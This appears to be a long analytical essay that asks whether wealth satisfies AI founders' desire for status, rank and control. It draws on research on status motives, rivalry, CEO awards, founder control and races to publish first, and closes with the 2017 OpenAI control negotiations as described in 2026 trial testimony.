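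Money seems to matter much less to self-esteem than respect. In five studies with 2,018 participants, *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* found that the respect people received predicted their self-esteem better than their socioeconomic status did. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis of 446 samples in which the average correlation between socioeconomic status and self-esteem was only 0.08. A founder could therefore be satisfied with their wealth long before they are satisfied with the respect they receive.

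The review doesn't combine the studies into an overall estimate, much of the evidence is correlational, and little research compares cultures. Some people also say they would rather not be near the top. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group, but only 55% of people asked about groups they really belonged to wanted to be at or near the top. Later studies suggested that people chose a lower rank because they thought the group expected it of them.

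Even if the desire for status passed all four tests, it would not necessarily be insatiable, because hunger would also pass them and a meal satisfies hunger.

### Whether people with status want it more

*The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (2020), by Anderson, Hildreth and Daron Sharps, directly tested whether having status satisfies the desire for it. The paper reports five studies with 6,426 participants in total, four of them preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. People with high status in their own groups wanted status more than people with low status did. People randomly assigned to feel high in status also wanted it more than those assigned to feel low. Having status therefore appears to cause some of the desire, so the difference within groups may not be only because people who want status work for it and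 get it. Part of the explanation was that people with high status were more confident that they could gain or keep it.

An earlier experiment by Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen (2012) had a similar result. They told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. According to Anderson and colleagues, these participants cared more than a comparison group about whether the other negotiator showed them respect.

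Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020), in *The more you have, the more you want?*, asked the same question about social class. Zhechen Wang described the studies in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Among more than 1,000 Americans, people who had higher incomes or considered themselves higher class agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want to have lots of money." Data on over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions showed the same pattern. Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps also found that upper-class people had a stronger desire for status than working-class people.

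In their experiments, Wang and colleagues asked participants to imagine starting a new life in a fictional society called Bimboola. People randomly assigned to be wealthy chose from mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays, while the rest chose from shabby houses, old cars and outings such as half a day of window-shopping. Afterwards, the wealthy group expressed a stronger desire for wealth and status. They were also more likely to say that their wealth defined who they were, which helped explain the difference. However, the wealth was imaginary, and spending a few minutes choosing luxuries might simply put people in the mood to want them.

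All of these studies have a measurement problem. A billionaire can agree with "I would like to be wealthy" without wanting another dollar, and people who say that respect matters to them may only want to keep the respect they have. The studies are good evidence that people do not stop caring about status when they get it. But the satiation argument is about how much people value rising further, and very few of the questions measured that.

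Nathan Pettit and colleagues (2010) found that people would pay more, and work harder, to avoid losing status than to gain it. The earlier worked example, a gamble between $1 trillion and $1 billion, gave first place a bonus of 5 units whether the founder was winning it or losing it. If losing first place hurt twice as much, costing a leader 10 units, the chance of success that a secure leader needs would rise from 81% to 86%, while the chance needed by a leader whom a rival is about to overtake would fall from 39% to 27%. The doubling is only an illustration, but any extra dislike of losing rank would make the secure leader more cautious and the threatened one more reckless.

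Studies of stress also suggest that people with high status react badly to threats. When students had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience, those with the highest status in their dormitory showed the largest rise in cortisol, a stress hormone. A study of army recruits found a similar pattern. Among professional baseball players who lost a salary arbitration hearing, performance fell most for those who had won the most awards and All-Star selections. Being well paid and widely admired does not seem to have protected them. But these findings are correlations, and the award-winning players' performance may have fallen more because it started higher.

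### Being respected and being respected more than others

A better test of satiation is whether people who already have a lot of respect gain anything from being ahead. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) brought students into a laboratory in groups of five. The students rated one another's status after reading made-up summaries of personality and emotional skill. The researchers then falsely told each student that their own status was either 4 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the average for the rest of the group was either 4 or 6. The students then filled in questionnaires about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and the analysis included 226 of them.

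Students with a 6 felt better when the others had a 4 than when everyone had a 6. The difference was about 0.37 standard deviations, but its p-value of 0.051 was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it is only suggestive on its own. There was clearer evidence that, overall, students felt worse when the rest of the group had higher status. When everyone was equal, students with a 6 felt no better than students with a 4. Anderson and Hildreth took this to refute the idea that people want respect for its own sake. That goes too far, because an experiment with fewer than 60 students in each condition could easily have missed a small benefit. The results did not depend on students' sex or on how narcissistic they were.

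A founder among equally famous founders is in much the same position as a student with a 6 in a group of sixes. If the experiment is a guide, fame alone would not satisfy that founder, because it would not place them above the others.

In a second study, 715 online workers chose between two groups. In one version, a person could have a status of 5 where others averaged 6, or a status of 4.5 where others averaged 4. Anderson and Hildreth converted such choices into a weight, γ, that runs from 0 for someone who cares only about the absolute level to 1 for someone who cares only about the comparison. For a person who finds the two options equally good,

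γ = ln(own status in the second group / own status in the first) / ln(others' status in the second group / others' status in the first)

Anyone who chose the second group therefore put a weight of at least ln(4.5/5) / ln(4/6), or 0.26, on the comparison. The same formula gives 0.33 for the Harvard survey question in which about half of respondents preferred $50,000 to $100,000. The online workers tended to prefer being ahead, even when everyone including themselves had less status as a result. As in the Harvard survey, their choices had no real consequences for them.

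*Status Goods* (2018), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Bruno Ferman and colleagues, reports an experiment in which customers of an Indonesian bank made real choices. The bank offered high-income customers a credit card upgrade, randomly assigning them an offer of either a platinum card or a plain-looking card with the same benefits. About 21% accepted the platinum card and 14% the plain one. Since the benefits were identical, the difference shows that some customers wanted the platinum label itself. Purchase data suggested that customers used platinum cards more in social settings, where other people could see them.

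The bank also had a more exclusive diamond card. When customers learned that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card, they became more likely to want the diamond one. Their own card had not changed, but it set them apart less. This is direct evidence from real decisions that well-off people can want higher status because others are catching up. But the customers were not billionaires, and a card is a cheap way to stand out.

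In the final experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, people whose self-esteem the researchers had raised became less interested in status goods, which gives some support to the idea that the desire for status can be satisfied in another way. Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan surveyed 528 Canadian students three times, two weeks apart. *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students who felt they had high status tended to become more grandiose, meaning more arrogant and self-promoting, and that grandiose students came to want status more. Students who felt liked and accepted tended to become less grandiose. Jordan called the findings preliminary, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to feel admired or liked. Still, the two studies raise the possibility that security about one's own worth calms a wish for status, and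 that more status may not provide that security.

### When a wish for status makes people behave better

A strong desire for status need not lead to bad conduct. In an experiment by Robb Willer (2009), participants could give money to a group fund. Willer then told some of them that the rest of the group found them highly prestigious and honourable, and told others that they were only moderately so. In the next round, those rated highly gave more than before, and those rated moderately gave less. Praise made people more generous because generosity was how they kept a good reputation in that group.

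People also tend to respect others less when they seem to want status. *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with 1,811 participants. In the first, 164 employees rated their coworkers. Coworkers in the top third for how much they seemed to want status averaged 4.46 out of 7 for respect and admiration, compared with 4.93 for those in the bottom third. The employees appeared to respect status-seekers less mainly because they saw them as selfish, since they did not rate them as less competent. A second sample of 352 employees gave a similar result, but also rated status-seekers as slightly less competent.

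Choi and Anderson then tested for cause and effect by describing a hard-working, pleasant colleague to 606 online participants. All of them read the same description of the colleague's conduct, but some read that a desire for status motivated it, some that a desire for achievement did, and some read nothing about motives. Participants gave the colleague less status when they thought status was the goal. A founder who wants admiration therefore has reason to avoid seeming to want it, and openly grabbing power would be a poor way to gain admiration.

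This restraint depends on what the founder wants. *Asymmetric Effects of Holding Power Versus Status* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found across four main studies that having power strengthened the desire for status, but having status did not necessarily strengthen the desire for power. It also found that people with power but little status became competitive towards group members who had the respect they lacked. So praising a founder might well increase their desire for praise without creating a desire for power. The danger may be greater when someone is already in charge and feels that others get the credit.

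### Rivals near the top of a ranking

*Ranks and Rivals* (2006), by Stephen Garcia, Avishalom Tor and Richard Gonzalez, reports six studies of how people behave towards close rivals. The participants, mostly students, imagined competing in various kinds of rankings. Those ranked second, with a rival in third, were less willing to accept an arrangement that was profitable for both sides than those ranked 202nd, with a rival in 203rd. The rivals were one place apart in both cases, so the difference came from how near they were to the top.

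Participants also became more competitive near the bottom of a ranking and around a meaningful threshold in the middle. This may help explain why British respondents seemed to give extra weight to people above them, while in California the lowest-paid staff reacted most. Both results could be right if people care about any meaningful threshold in a ranking.

The finding bears on mergers and safety agreements between AI companies. Two leading companies might both gain from sharing safety research, yet one might refuse because the other would gain more. Companies ranked fifth and sixth should find it easier to agree, unless some threshold separates them, such as being big enough to attract government contracts. But participants in these studies gave up only imaginary profits. With billions of dollars at stake, directors and investors would object if a founder turned down a good deal out of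 rivalry.

The number of competitors also seems to affect how hard people try. In *The N-Effect*, Garcia and Tor (2009) asked students to complete a short, easy quiz as fast as they could without losing accuracy, and offered $5 to the fastest fifth. Students who thought they had 10 competitors took about 29 seconds, and those who thought they had 100 took about 33, although the share of winners was the same. Garcia and Tor attribute the difference to people comparing themselves with others more readily in a small field. Other researchers have suggested instead that it arises because, when luck plays a part, the chance of reaching the top fifth can differ with the size of the group. On either account, we should expect people to try hard in a field of half a dozen companies.

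Gavin Kilduff and colleagues use "rivalry" in a narrower sense, for a relationship between particular competitors that makes winning matter more than the prize alone would. It tends to develop from similarity, repeated contests and close results. For *Driven to Win* (2014), Kilduff analysed six years of races organised by a running club and identified each runner's likely rivals from these features. Runners were about 5 seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race. This is a correlation, and runners may be more likely to enter a race against a rival when they are in good shape. But the result fits the laboratory evidence that people try harder against someone they compare themselves with.

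Several AI founders have the kind of history Kilduff describes. Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and the two companies have released competing models for years. Effort is usually welcome in a runner, but an AI company that works faster because of a rivalry may also take less care.

### Cheating and sabotage

In *Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), Kilduff, Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in experiments that people who were competing against a rival, or had been thinking about one, were more willing to use deceptive negotiating tactics and more likely to misreport how well they had done. They also found that players in Italy's top football league received more yellow and red cards in matches between rival teams. The football data show real misconduct, but they don't establish that rivalry caused it, since referees may be stricter and crowds louder at such matches. The experiments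 are better evidence that rivalry is the cause, although the lies in them were small and participants risked no more than embarrassment.

Some people will also pay to harm competitors when only rank is at stake. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval (2014) paid participants a flat wage for a task, so working harder earned them no more money. Participants nonetheless worked harder when they learned how they ranked. Some also spent their own money to raise their rank by sabotaging other people's work or inflating their own results.

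The satiation argument cannot explain the sabotage, because the saboteurs wanted something other than money. However, they were a minority, and the cost was trivial, so the experiment is weak evidence that a founder would break the law, even if the motive were the same. It is more relevant to lesser misconduct that also costs little, such as training a model to do well on a benchmark or spreading doubts about a competitor's safety record.

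Other researchers have attributed unethical behavior to wealth or class itself. In 2012, Paul Piff and colleagues published a widely reported set of studies on this question. In the field studies, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians at road junctions in California. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* describes two large, preregistered replications of these field studies, neither of which found that people of higher socioeconomic status behaved worse. Being rich is therefore poor evidence that a founder will break rules. The studies of rivalry and ranking give more reason to look at the competition a founder faces.

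### Taking risks to catch up

In the earlier worked example, a wish for rank made challengers more willing to gamble. Michael Kirchler, Florian Lindner and Utz Weitzel tested this in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), using investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Some participants saw only their own results, some also saw a ranking that did not affect their pay, and some were paid according to their rank.

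Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking that did not affect their pay, and also when their pay depended on rank. The students reacted only when pay depended on rank. The ranking affected male and female professionals equally, and the effect persisted when the researchers described the task in abstract terms instead of as an investment.

In the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han, players who fell behind also became less likely to win a reward, so the effect of rank alone was unclear. The ranking in the finance experiments carried no reward, so the professionals seem to have disliked being ranked low for its own sake. The contrast with students matters for most of the studies in this field, because people who have chosen a competitive career, or spent years in one, may care about rank more than students do. If so, experiments on students would underestimate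 how founders react. But the professionals were gambling modest sums in a game, and taking an extra risk there does not show that they would risk their careers.

Rivalry can have a similar effect without a ranking. In *Going for It on Fourth Down* (2018), Christopher To, Kilduff and colleagues found that American football teams chose riskier plays against rivals. They then ran an experiment in which people competed face to face, and those matched with a rival again took more risk. Their hearts also beat faster, which suggests that excitement was part of the reason.

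The study with the highest stakes, *Killer Incentives* (Philipp Ager, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022), used records of more than 5,000 German fighter pilots in the Second World War. The German armed forces occasionally praised a pilot by name in their daily bulletin. Afterwards, pilots who had once served with him shot down more aircraft and were more likely to die. The reaction was stronger among those who had worked closely with him or came from the same part of Germany. These former comrades were by then flying elsewhere, so a change in local fighting conditions is unlikely to explain both his success and their behaviour.

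The best pilots responded mainly by winning more fights. Average pilots won few extra victories, and their deaths rose much more. The pilots had to fly in any case, and a state at war had trained them to value such honours. But they had more to lose than a fortune, and praise for another man was enough to make them take greater risks with their lives.

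## Records of chief executives, founders and scientists

American business magazines regularly name a chief executive of the year or list the best managers. An award suddenly raises the winner's status and shows competitors that someone is ahead of them. Chief executives of large companies are usually rich, though few are billionaires, and their decisions can cost shareholders a great deal. Their reactions to these awards are therefore more relevant to AI founders than the choices of students playing for a few dollars.

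### Award winners and the competitors they beat

Magazines tend to give awards to executives whose companies have just done unusually well, and such results tend to fade with or without an award, so comparing winners with all other executives would be misleading. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) instead matched winners with executives who had not won but whose companies and recent results made an award about as likely. After the award, the winners' companies did worse than the matched companies and worse than they had done before. The winners' pay still rose, both in dollars and relative to that of other top executives. The winners also joined more outside boards, wrote more books, and were more likely to use accounting choices to improve their reported profits. These effects were strongest in companies with weak corporate governance, where shareholders have little control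 over managers.

The winners seem to have turned their new status into money and further recognition. That fits the experiments in which people with high status wanted more of it. But publishers and boards approach celebrities more often than they approach other people, so the winners may simply have accepted offers they would also have liked before they won.

*Ripple Effects of CEO Awards* (Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson, 2017) studied chief executives in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, who competed in the same markets as an award winner but had not won. According to *Sore Losers*, a summary from Rice Business, where two of the researchers worked, the study usually compared each competitor's acquisitions of other companies in the four years before an award with those in the four years after. It did the same for a comparison group of acquiring companies that shared industries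 with the losing competitors but not with the winner. The rise in the number of acquisitions was 8.2% higher among the competitors than in the comparison group, and the rise in their value was 70.9% higher, so the losers reacted mainly by making bigger deals.

Investors reacted less favourably to these deals than to those the same executives had announced before the award. Shi suggested in the Kelley School of Business's *Study considers ripple effects of CEO awards* (2017) that acquisitions appeal to an overlooked executive because they attract business media coverage and make the company larger.

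The comparison companies were not in the winner's market, so a boom in that market could explain why only competitors' acquisitions rose. The winner might get an award for the results while competitors bought companies to expand. However, a boom would not obviously explain why the reaction was strongest among executives who had been likely to win but did not, although they may also have run stronger companies with more money to spend. The result bears on the surveys' disagreement about how much first place matters. In California, staff just below the median for pay hardly reacted to learning their rank, but these executives reacted most when they had only just missed the top.

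*Competing with Superstars*, by Ammann, Horsch and Oesch, reached a more favourable conclusion about the losers. After an award, competitors' share prices did well, and their companies took more risks, innovated more and performed better. Both studies can be right, because an executive who wants to catch up may make a bad acquisition and also pay for good research, and investors' reaction to a single deal is only a small part of a share's performance over several years. Both suggest that executives take bolder decisions after a competitor gains status. Neither measured harm to people outside the company, which is the main worry about AI.

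Goel and Thakor (2009), in *Do Envious CEOs Cause Merger Waves?*, asked whether envy among executives could explain why acquisitions come in waves. Economists often attribute a wave to something that affects many companies at once, such as deregulation. In Goel and Thakor's theory, executives care about how much they can consume and also envy those who can consume more, so an unusual opportunity at one company is enough to start a wave.

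In an invented example, several executives earn $5 million each. Any of them could raise their pay by $1 million by making an acquisition, because larger companies pay more, but the extra work and risk would be as bad for them as losing $1.2 million, so none of them does. Then one executive gets a rare chance to make a good acquisition and starts earning $7 million. Suppose every dollar by which this person is ahead bothers the others as much as losing 50 cents. An acquisition would now bring each of them $1 million in pay and $500,000 worth of relief from envy, which together outweigh the extra work and risk. They all start buying companies, although their own businesses haven't changed.

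To test the theory, Goel and Thakor compared acquisitions made early in a wave with later ones. As they predicted, the earlier deals produced better returns for the buyer's shareholders and larger pay rises for its managers. This comparison is weaker than the other two because early buyers can choose the best targets, which could produce the same results without envy. The theory also concerns envy of what money buys, so the results cannot show that executives want rank apart from money.

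### What founders give up to stay in charge

A founder who turns down investors to stay in charge may be giving up their own money, whereas an executive who makes a bad acquisition mostly wastes shareholders' money. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) illustrates the founder's choice with Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats, and the board later replaced him with a more experienced chief executive. The company sold for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. He funded his next company, New Relic, with his own money for as long as he could, and made sure to keep control of the board and remain chief executive.

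Founders face this choice because they rarely have everything a company needs. Co-founders, experienced managers and investors can supply what is missing, but the best of them tend to ask for shares or a say in decisions. Wasserman compared founders' control with company value in surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. Each company scored one point for control if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Its value was what investors judged it to be worth, before adding their own money, when it last raised funds.

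Companies whose founders kept more control were worth less. Wasserman compared companies with one another and also compared the 49% that had answered more than once with themselves over time, which removes lasting differences such as the quality of the original idea. Wasserman reports that each point of control reduced a company's value by 22.0% in the first comparison and 17.1% in the second. These figures are slightly too high because they are the gains from giving up a point. The underlying estimates imply that keeping a point reduces value by about 18% and 15%, respectively.

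Companies up to two years old showed no clear difference, perhaps because a founder with technical skills is often the best person to lead a company while it develops its first product. The difference was clear from the third year, and it was about as large in industries that need a lot of capital as in those that need little.

The figures do not prove that keeping control lowers a company's value. A founder who cannot find an investor keeps full control without choosing to, and investors may demand board seats because a company is already doing well. Wasserman got similar results after several statistical adjustments for such problems, but did not assume that the effect runs in only one direction.

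The study also measured the value of companies, not the wealth of their founders. Suppose a founder who gives up both points ends up with 40% of a company worth $100 million. On the lower of the two estimates, the company would be worth about $73 million if the founder kept both. The founder would be about as rich with 55% of that company, and richer with 60%. A founder who insists on control may therefore give up much less money than the company loses in value, or none.

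A founder who knowingly gives up money for control, as Cirne seems to have been willing to do at New Relic, has a motive beyond wealth, but that motive need not be rank. The founder may want independence, or may want to protect an idea from people who would change it. The wish for control can even conflict with the wish for rank. Wasserman also describes the founder of Steria, an information technology company, who wanted to be "master of his own destiny". He did without co-founders and outside capital and remained chief executive, but the company grew much more slowly. A founder who mainly wanted to beat other companies should have taken the money and accepted the risk of losing the job. An AI founder faces the same choice, unless special voting shares allow the founder to take investors' money and keep control.

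Most people who start businesses do not seem to be trying to beat anyone. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used a survey that asked 1,214 Americans for up to two reasons why they were starting a business. About 51% gave a non-monetary reason, such as being their own boss, setting their own hours or having a passion for the work. About 41% mentioned a good business idea or new product, and 34% mentioned income. Only 24% wanted the business to become as large as possible, and the median owner expected to have four employees after five years.

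People who gave non-monetary reasons were less ambitious than the rest. The most ambitious tenth of those who gave such reasons, but did not mention a new idea or product, expected to have at least 15 employees after five years, compared with at least 40 for the most ambitious tenth of those who mentioned a new idea or product but no non-monetary reason. A non-monetary motive for starting a business is therefore poor evidence of a wish to lead an industry. Most of the businesses were also very different from an AI company. Small American firms are typically run by people such as plumbers, lawyers and shopkeepers. Hurst and Pugsley suggest that research on businesses that want to grow could use companies that seek venture capital.

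Wasserman cites research by Edward Roberts on a closer group, graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had started high-technology companies. They too said that independence and challenge mattered more to them than financial gain. But people may prefer to give these reasons because wanting to be rich or to beat others sounds worse. Founders can also face pressure to show investors that they want to get rich. In another study Wasserman cites, two entrepreneurs said they had trouble raising money because venture capitalists thought they did not care enough about getting rich.

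### Races to publish first

Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. This competition is closer to a race for first place than anything in the business records, and structural biology has unusually good data on it. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, often some time before they publish.

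Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to find teams working on the same structure at about the same time. They compared each losing team with the team that beat it. This is a much closer match than the business studies could make, because both teams had chosen the same protein and nearly finished.

Losing a race to publish first did less harm than the structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein thought. The losing teams were 2.6% less likely to publish and 20% less likely to get into a leading journal. When both teams published, the losers' papers received more than 40% of the two papers' combined citations, compared with the roughly half they would have received if being first had made no difference.

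The fear of losing can still affect the work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a model in which scientists choose whether to take on a project and how long to spend on it. More time improves the work but gives rivals a chance to publish first. A simplified version shows how the choice works. Let g be the proportion by which another month would improve the value of a paper, h the chance that a rival publishes during that month, and ℓ the share of the paper's value that its authors would then lose. Waiting is worthwhile if

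(1 + g)(1 − hℓ) > 1

| Chance that a rival publishes this month | Improvement needed if losing costs 30% of the value | Improvement needed if losing costs everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 25% |

In the cases in the first two rows, a team that expects to improve its paper by 5% should wait if losing the race would reduce the paper's value by 30%. It should publish at once in all three cases if it believes that losing would wipe out the paper's value. Scientists who overestimate how much they would lose will therefore rush when they have no good reason to.

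A project's importance raises the value of waiting and the loss from being beaten in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the formula. It still matters because it attracts rivals, which raises the chance of being beaten. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will rush the most promising projects the most and do their lowest-quality work on them.

Hill and Stein tested this with objective measures of quality that the archive records for every structure. They estimated how promising each structure had looked in advance. The more promising structures attracted more competition, took less time to finish and were of lower quality. If promising proteins were harder to work on, that could explain the lower quality, but less clearly the shorter time. The links between a project's promise, haste and quality were weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.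 Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company deciding whether to spend another month testing a model. As in the race models, the company has more reason to hurry if rivals are close or second place seems worth very little.

A careful scientist gets much of the credit for a more accurate protein structure, but much of the benefit of an AI company's safety testing goes to people outside the company. The g that matters to a founder may therefore be far smaller than the g that matters to everyone else, which makes haste more likely than in science. Mistakes in AI may also be harder to correct. Another team can improve a poor protein structure later, as Hill and Stein's estimate of the cost assumes, but a sufficiently dangerous AI system might do irreversible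 damage.

The winner of a race to publish is also much easier to identify than the winner of a race to build transformative AI. A protein structure is a definite result with a date, while people might recognise transformative AI only years later, from its effects on the economy, and founders could argue indefinitely about who built it first. This makes the honour less certain, but it could also turn every major release into a race, since nobody would know in advance which one historians would credit as the first.

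The runner-up in AI might still do well, just as biologists who lost a race to publish still received a large share of the citations. If founders are as pessimistic about losing as the biologists were, they will take more risks to be first than the advantage of winning justifies.

### Wanting rank for what it brings

In all these cases, people may want rank because it helps their careers or raises their pay. Award winners got larger pay packages, and executives usually earn more when their companies grow, so an executive who lost an award could make acquisitions simply to earn more. Credit is "the currency of scientific careers," according to slides for Hill and Stein's paper.

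Some evidence supports this explanation. Scientists whose careers depended less on being first showed less of the pattern, which would be unexpected if scientists hurried only for the honour, though they may have chosen such jobs because they cared less about being first. Ammann and colleagues found that competitors' share prices rose more after an award when the competitors' chief executives were not well protected from dismissal. These executives may have felt more pressure to catch up, though their boards may also have been better at making them use the company's money well.

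If executives reacted to being beaten only because it affected their careers and pay, the records would give the satiation argument some support. A founder with several billion dollars and secure control needs neither a raise nor another job, and so should react less than an ordinary chief executive. The most direct test would compare how richer and poorer executives react when a competitor wins an award. If they want rank for the money, the reaction should shrink as their wealth grows. None of these studies reports that comparison, so they cannot show whether very rich executives still want rank.

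The people in these records were also unusual before the events studied. Chief executives are chosen after years of competition for promotion, which probably favours people who like to win, and starting a company appeals to people who are confident or hate taking orders. Shi and colleagues compared executives before and after an award, and Wasserman compared companies with themselves, so lasting traits alone should not have produced their results. But the results come from this sort of person, and someone with a different temperament might not react to a competitor's award at all.

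AI founders are unusual too, partly in other ways. Many chose the field because they believed AI would change the world, and some were known as researchers before they ran companies. Some have also raised enormous sums while keeping control, which few founders manage, and so have avoided much of the choice between money and control that Wasserman describes. Data on average startups may therefore be a poor guide to how much money AI founders would give up to stay in charge, and Wasserman's data don't measure how much they would give up to be first.

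## What documents and conduct reveal about AI company leaders

AI founders have left an unusually full record of what they wanted, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of private emails and notes before a jury in 2026. Money, rank, control and distrust of rivals could each keep a very rich founder in the race. Distrust here means believing that a rival would build AI carelessly or use it badly. These motives can lead to the same behavior during the race, but founders with different motives should respond differently if offered a way out.

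| Main motive | Sell votes for cash? | Accept a tie for first place? | Accept a trusted rival's victory? | Accept a neutral body in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, at the right price | Yes, if a tie pays well | Yes, with compensation | Yes, with compensation |
| Rank | Yes, if the founder still gets the credit | No | No | Yes, if someone can still come first |
| Control | No | Yes, if the founder still runs the company | Yes, if the company stays independent | No |
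| Distrust of rivals | Only to a trusted buyer | Only with a trusted rival | Yes | Yes, if it restrains rivals too |

A trusted rival is one the founder believes would build AI safely and use it well. A neutral body, such as an international agency, would make the final decisions about every company's most advanced systems.

The question about a trusted rival best distinguishes a desire for rank from distrust, and the question about a neutral body best identifies a wish for control. One answer is rarely enough, because someone who refuses to sell votes may want control or may think the buyer would misuse the technology, and people can have several of these motives at once. No founder has received all four offers, so the evidence comes from decisions founders have made in similar situations.

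### The 2017 talks about control of OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. According to Fortune (2026), Musk traced OpenAI's origin to a clash with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist". By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) later published many of their emails.

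Musk set out his terms in an email that September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or more likely 16. He described a quarter of the influence as his "min comfort level".

Musk's four seats would have been 57% of a board of seven, 33% of a board of 12 and 25% of a board of 16. But under the email's terms, all but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new one, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, keeping him in control, for as long as he wanted. The three co-founders could also have blocked new directors, but they had little reason to, since Musk's side would outvote them until the board grew. The company's need for money would probably have forced Musk to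 admit investors' directors eventually.

Both sides' testimony fits these terms. Musk told jurors that he had expected his majority stake to shrink quickly as investors joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had promised at the time that it would, but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children. A wish for rank would not explain that answer, since nobody can inherit the achievement of having been first. However, the remark was offhand, and Altman was recalling it more than eight years later as Musk's opponent in court.

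Musk also wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, then his liaison with OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, he said that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. If so, the satiation argument might not apply even to a founder who wanted only money. A few billion dollars will buy more comfort than anyone can use, but would cover only a small part of the cost of such a city. Until the founder has the full $80 billion, each extra billion may be worth as much as the one before.

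Musk's later conduct counts against money as his main motive. OpenAI says it offered him shares in its for-profit arm several times and he declined. The shares would have given him wealth without control, so someone who mainly wanted control might turn them down. But he may also have thought they would never be worth much. In December 2018 he said OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering compared with Google unless it changed dramatically.

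The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm backed OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that Musk had promised OpenAI a billion dollars and then reneged because he wanted to be in charge, "as far as I can tell".

It is harder to tell whether Musk wanted control for its own sake or because he distrusted everyone else. The emails show that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use AI to create a dictatorship. Someone with that fear might want control to prevent such a dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared the fear, but they wrote to Musk on 20 September that his terms gave him, too, a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They said that some other structure could avoid this.

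Nine minutes later Musk ended the talks. If he had only wanted to prevent a dictatorship, he should have wanted to hear about the other structure. But he testified that he was angry because his co-founders had gone back on an agreement. He also said in his reply that OpenAI could continue as a nonprofit, which he would not have owned, though he refused to fund it until the others firmly committed to stay. The exchange is good evidence that control mattered a great deal to Musk, but it doesn't show why.

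### The chief executive's title

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. They told Altman that they did not understand why the title was so important to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

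The title gives a majority shareholder little extra formal control, so wanting it for recognition suggests a wish for status. But recognition can also be useful to someone who wants power, because staff and investors tend to follow the person they believe is in charge. By early November, Musk appeared less attached to titles. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk offered to give donors fancy titles and "diminish my own title" if that helped to raise money.

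The published emails do not include Altman's answer to the question about the title. After Musk ended the talks, Altman wrote only that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He testified in 2026 that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). That is a reason to oppose Musk's terms, but someone who wanted the top job himself would also have opposed them.

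Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through the startup incubator Y Combinator, which he used to run. Money therefore doesn't easily explain why he has stayed in charge. It is unclear whether he mainly wants control, rank or the good he says AI will do.

### Private notes about money and winning

Brockman was more open about money, at least in his journal. In August 2017, while considering whether OpenAI should make a profit, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about the entry at the trial. Brockman said that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI, for which he had paid nothing, was worth close to $30 billion, and he conceded that he had not given back the other $29 billion.

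Brockman's case is the closest thing in the record to a direct test of whether people stop wanting more money once they have enough, because he had named a sum and then received about 30 times as much. If the first billion satisfied him, he could have given the rest away with little loss to his wellbeing. But keeping shares takes no effort or risk, so he may have kept them by default. The journal entry also doesn't show what billionaires want, since he was asking how to become one.

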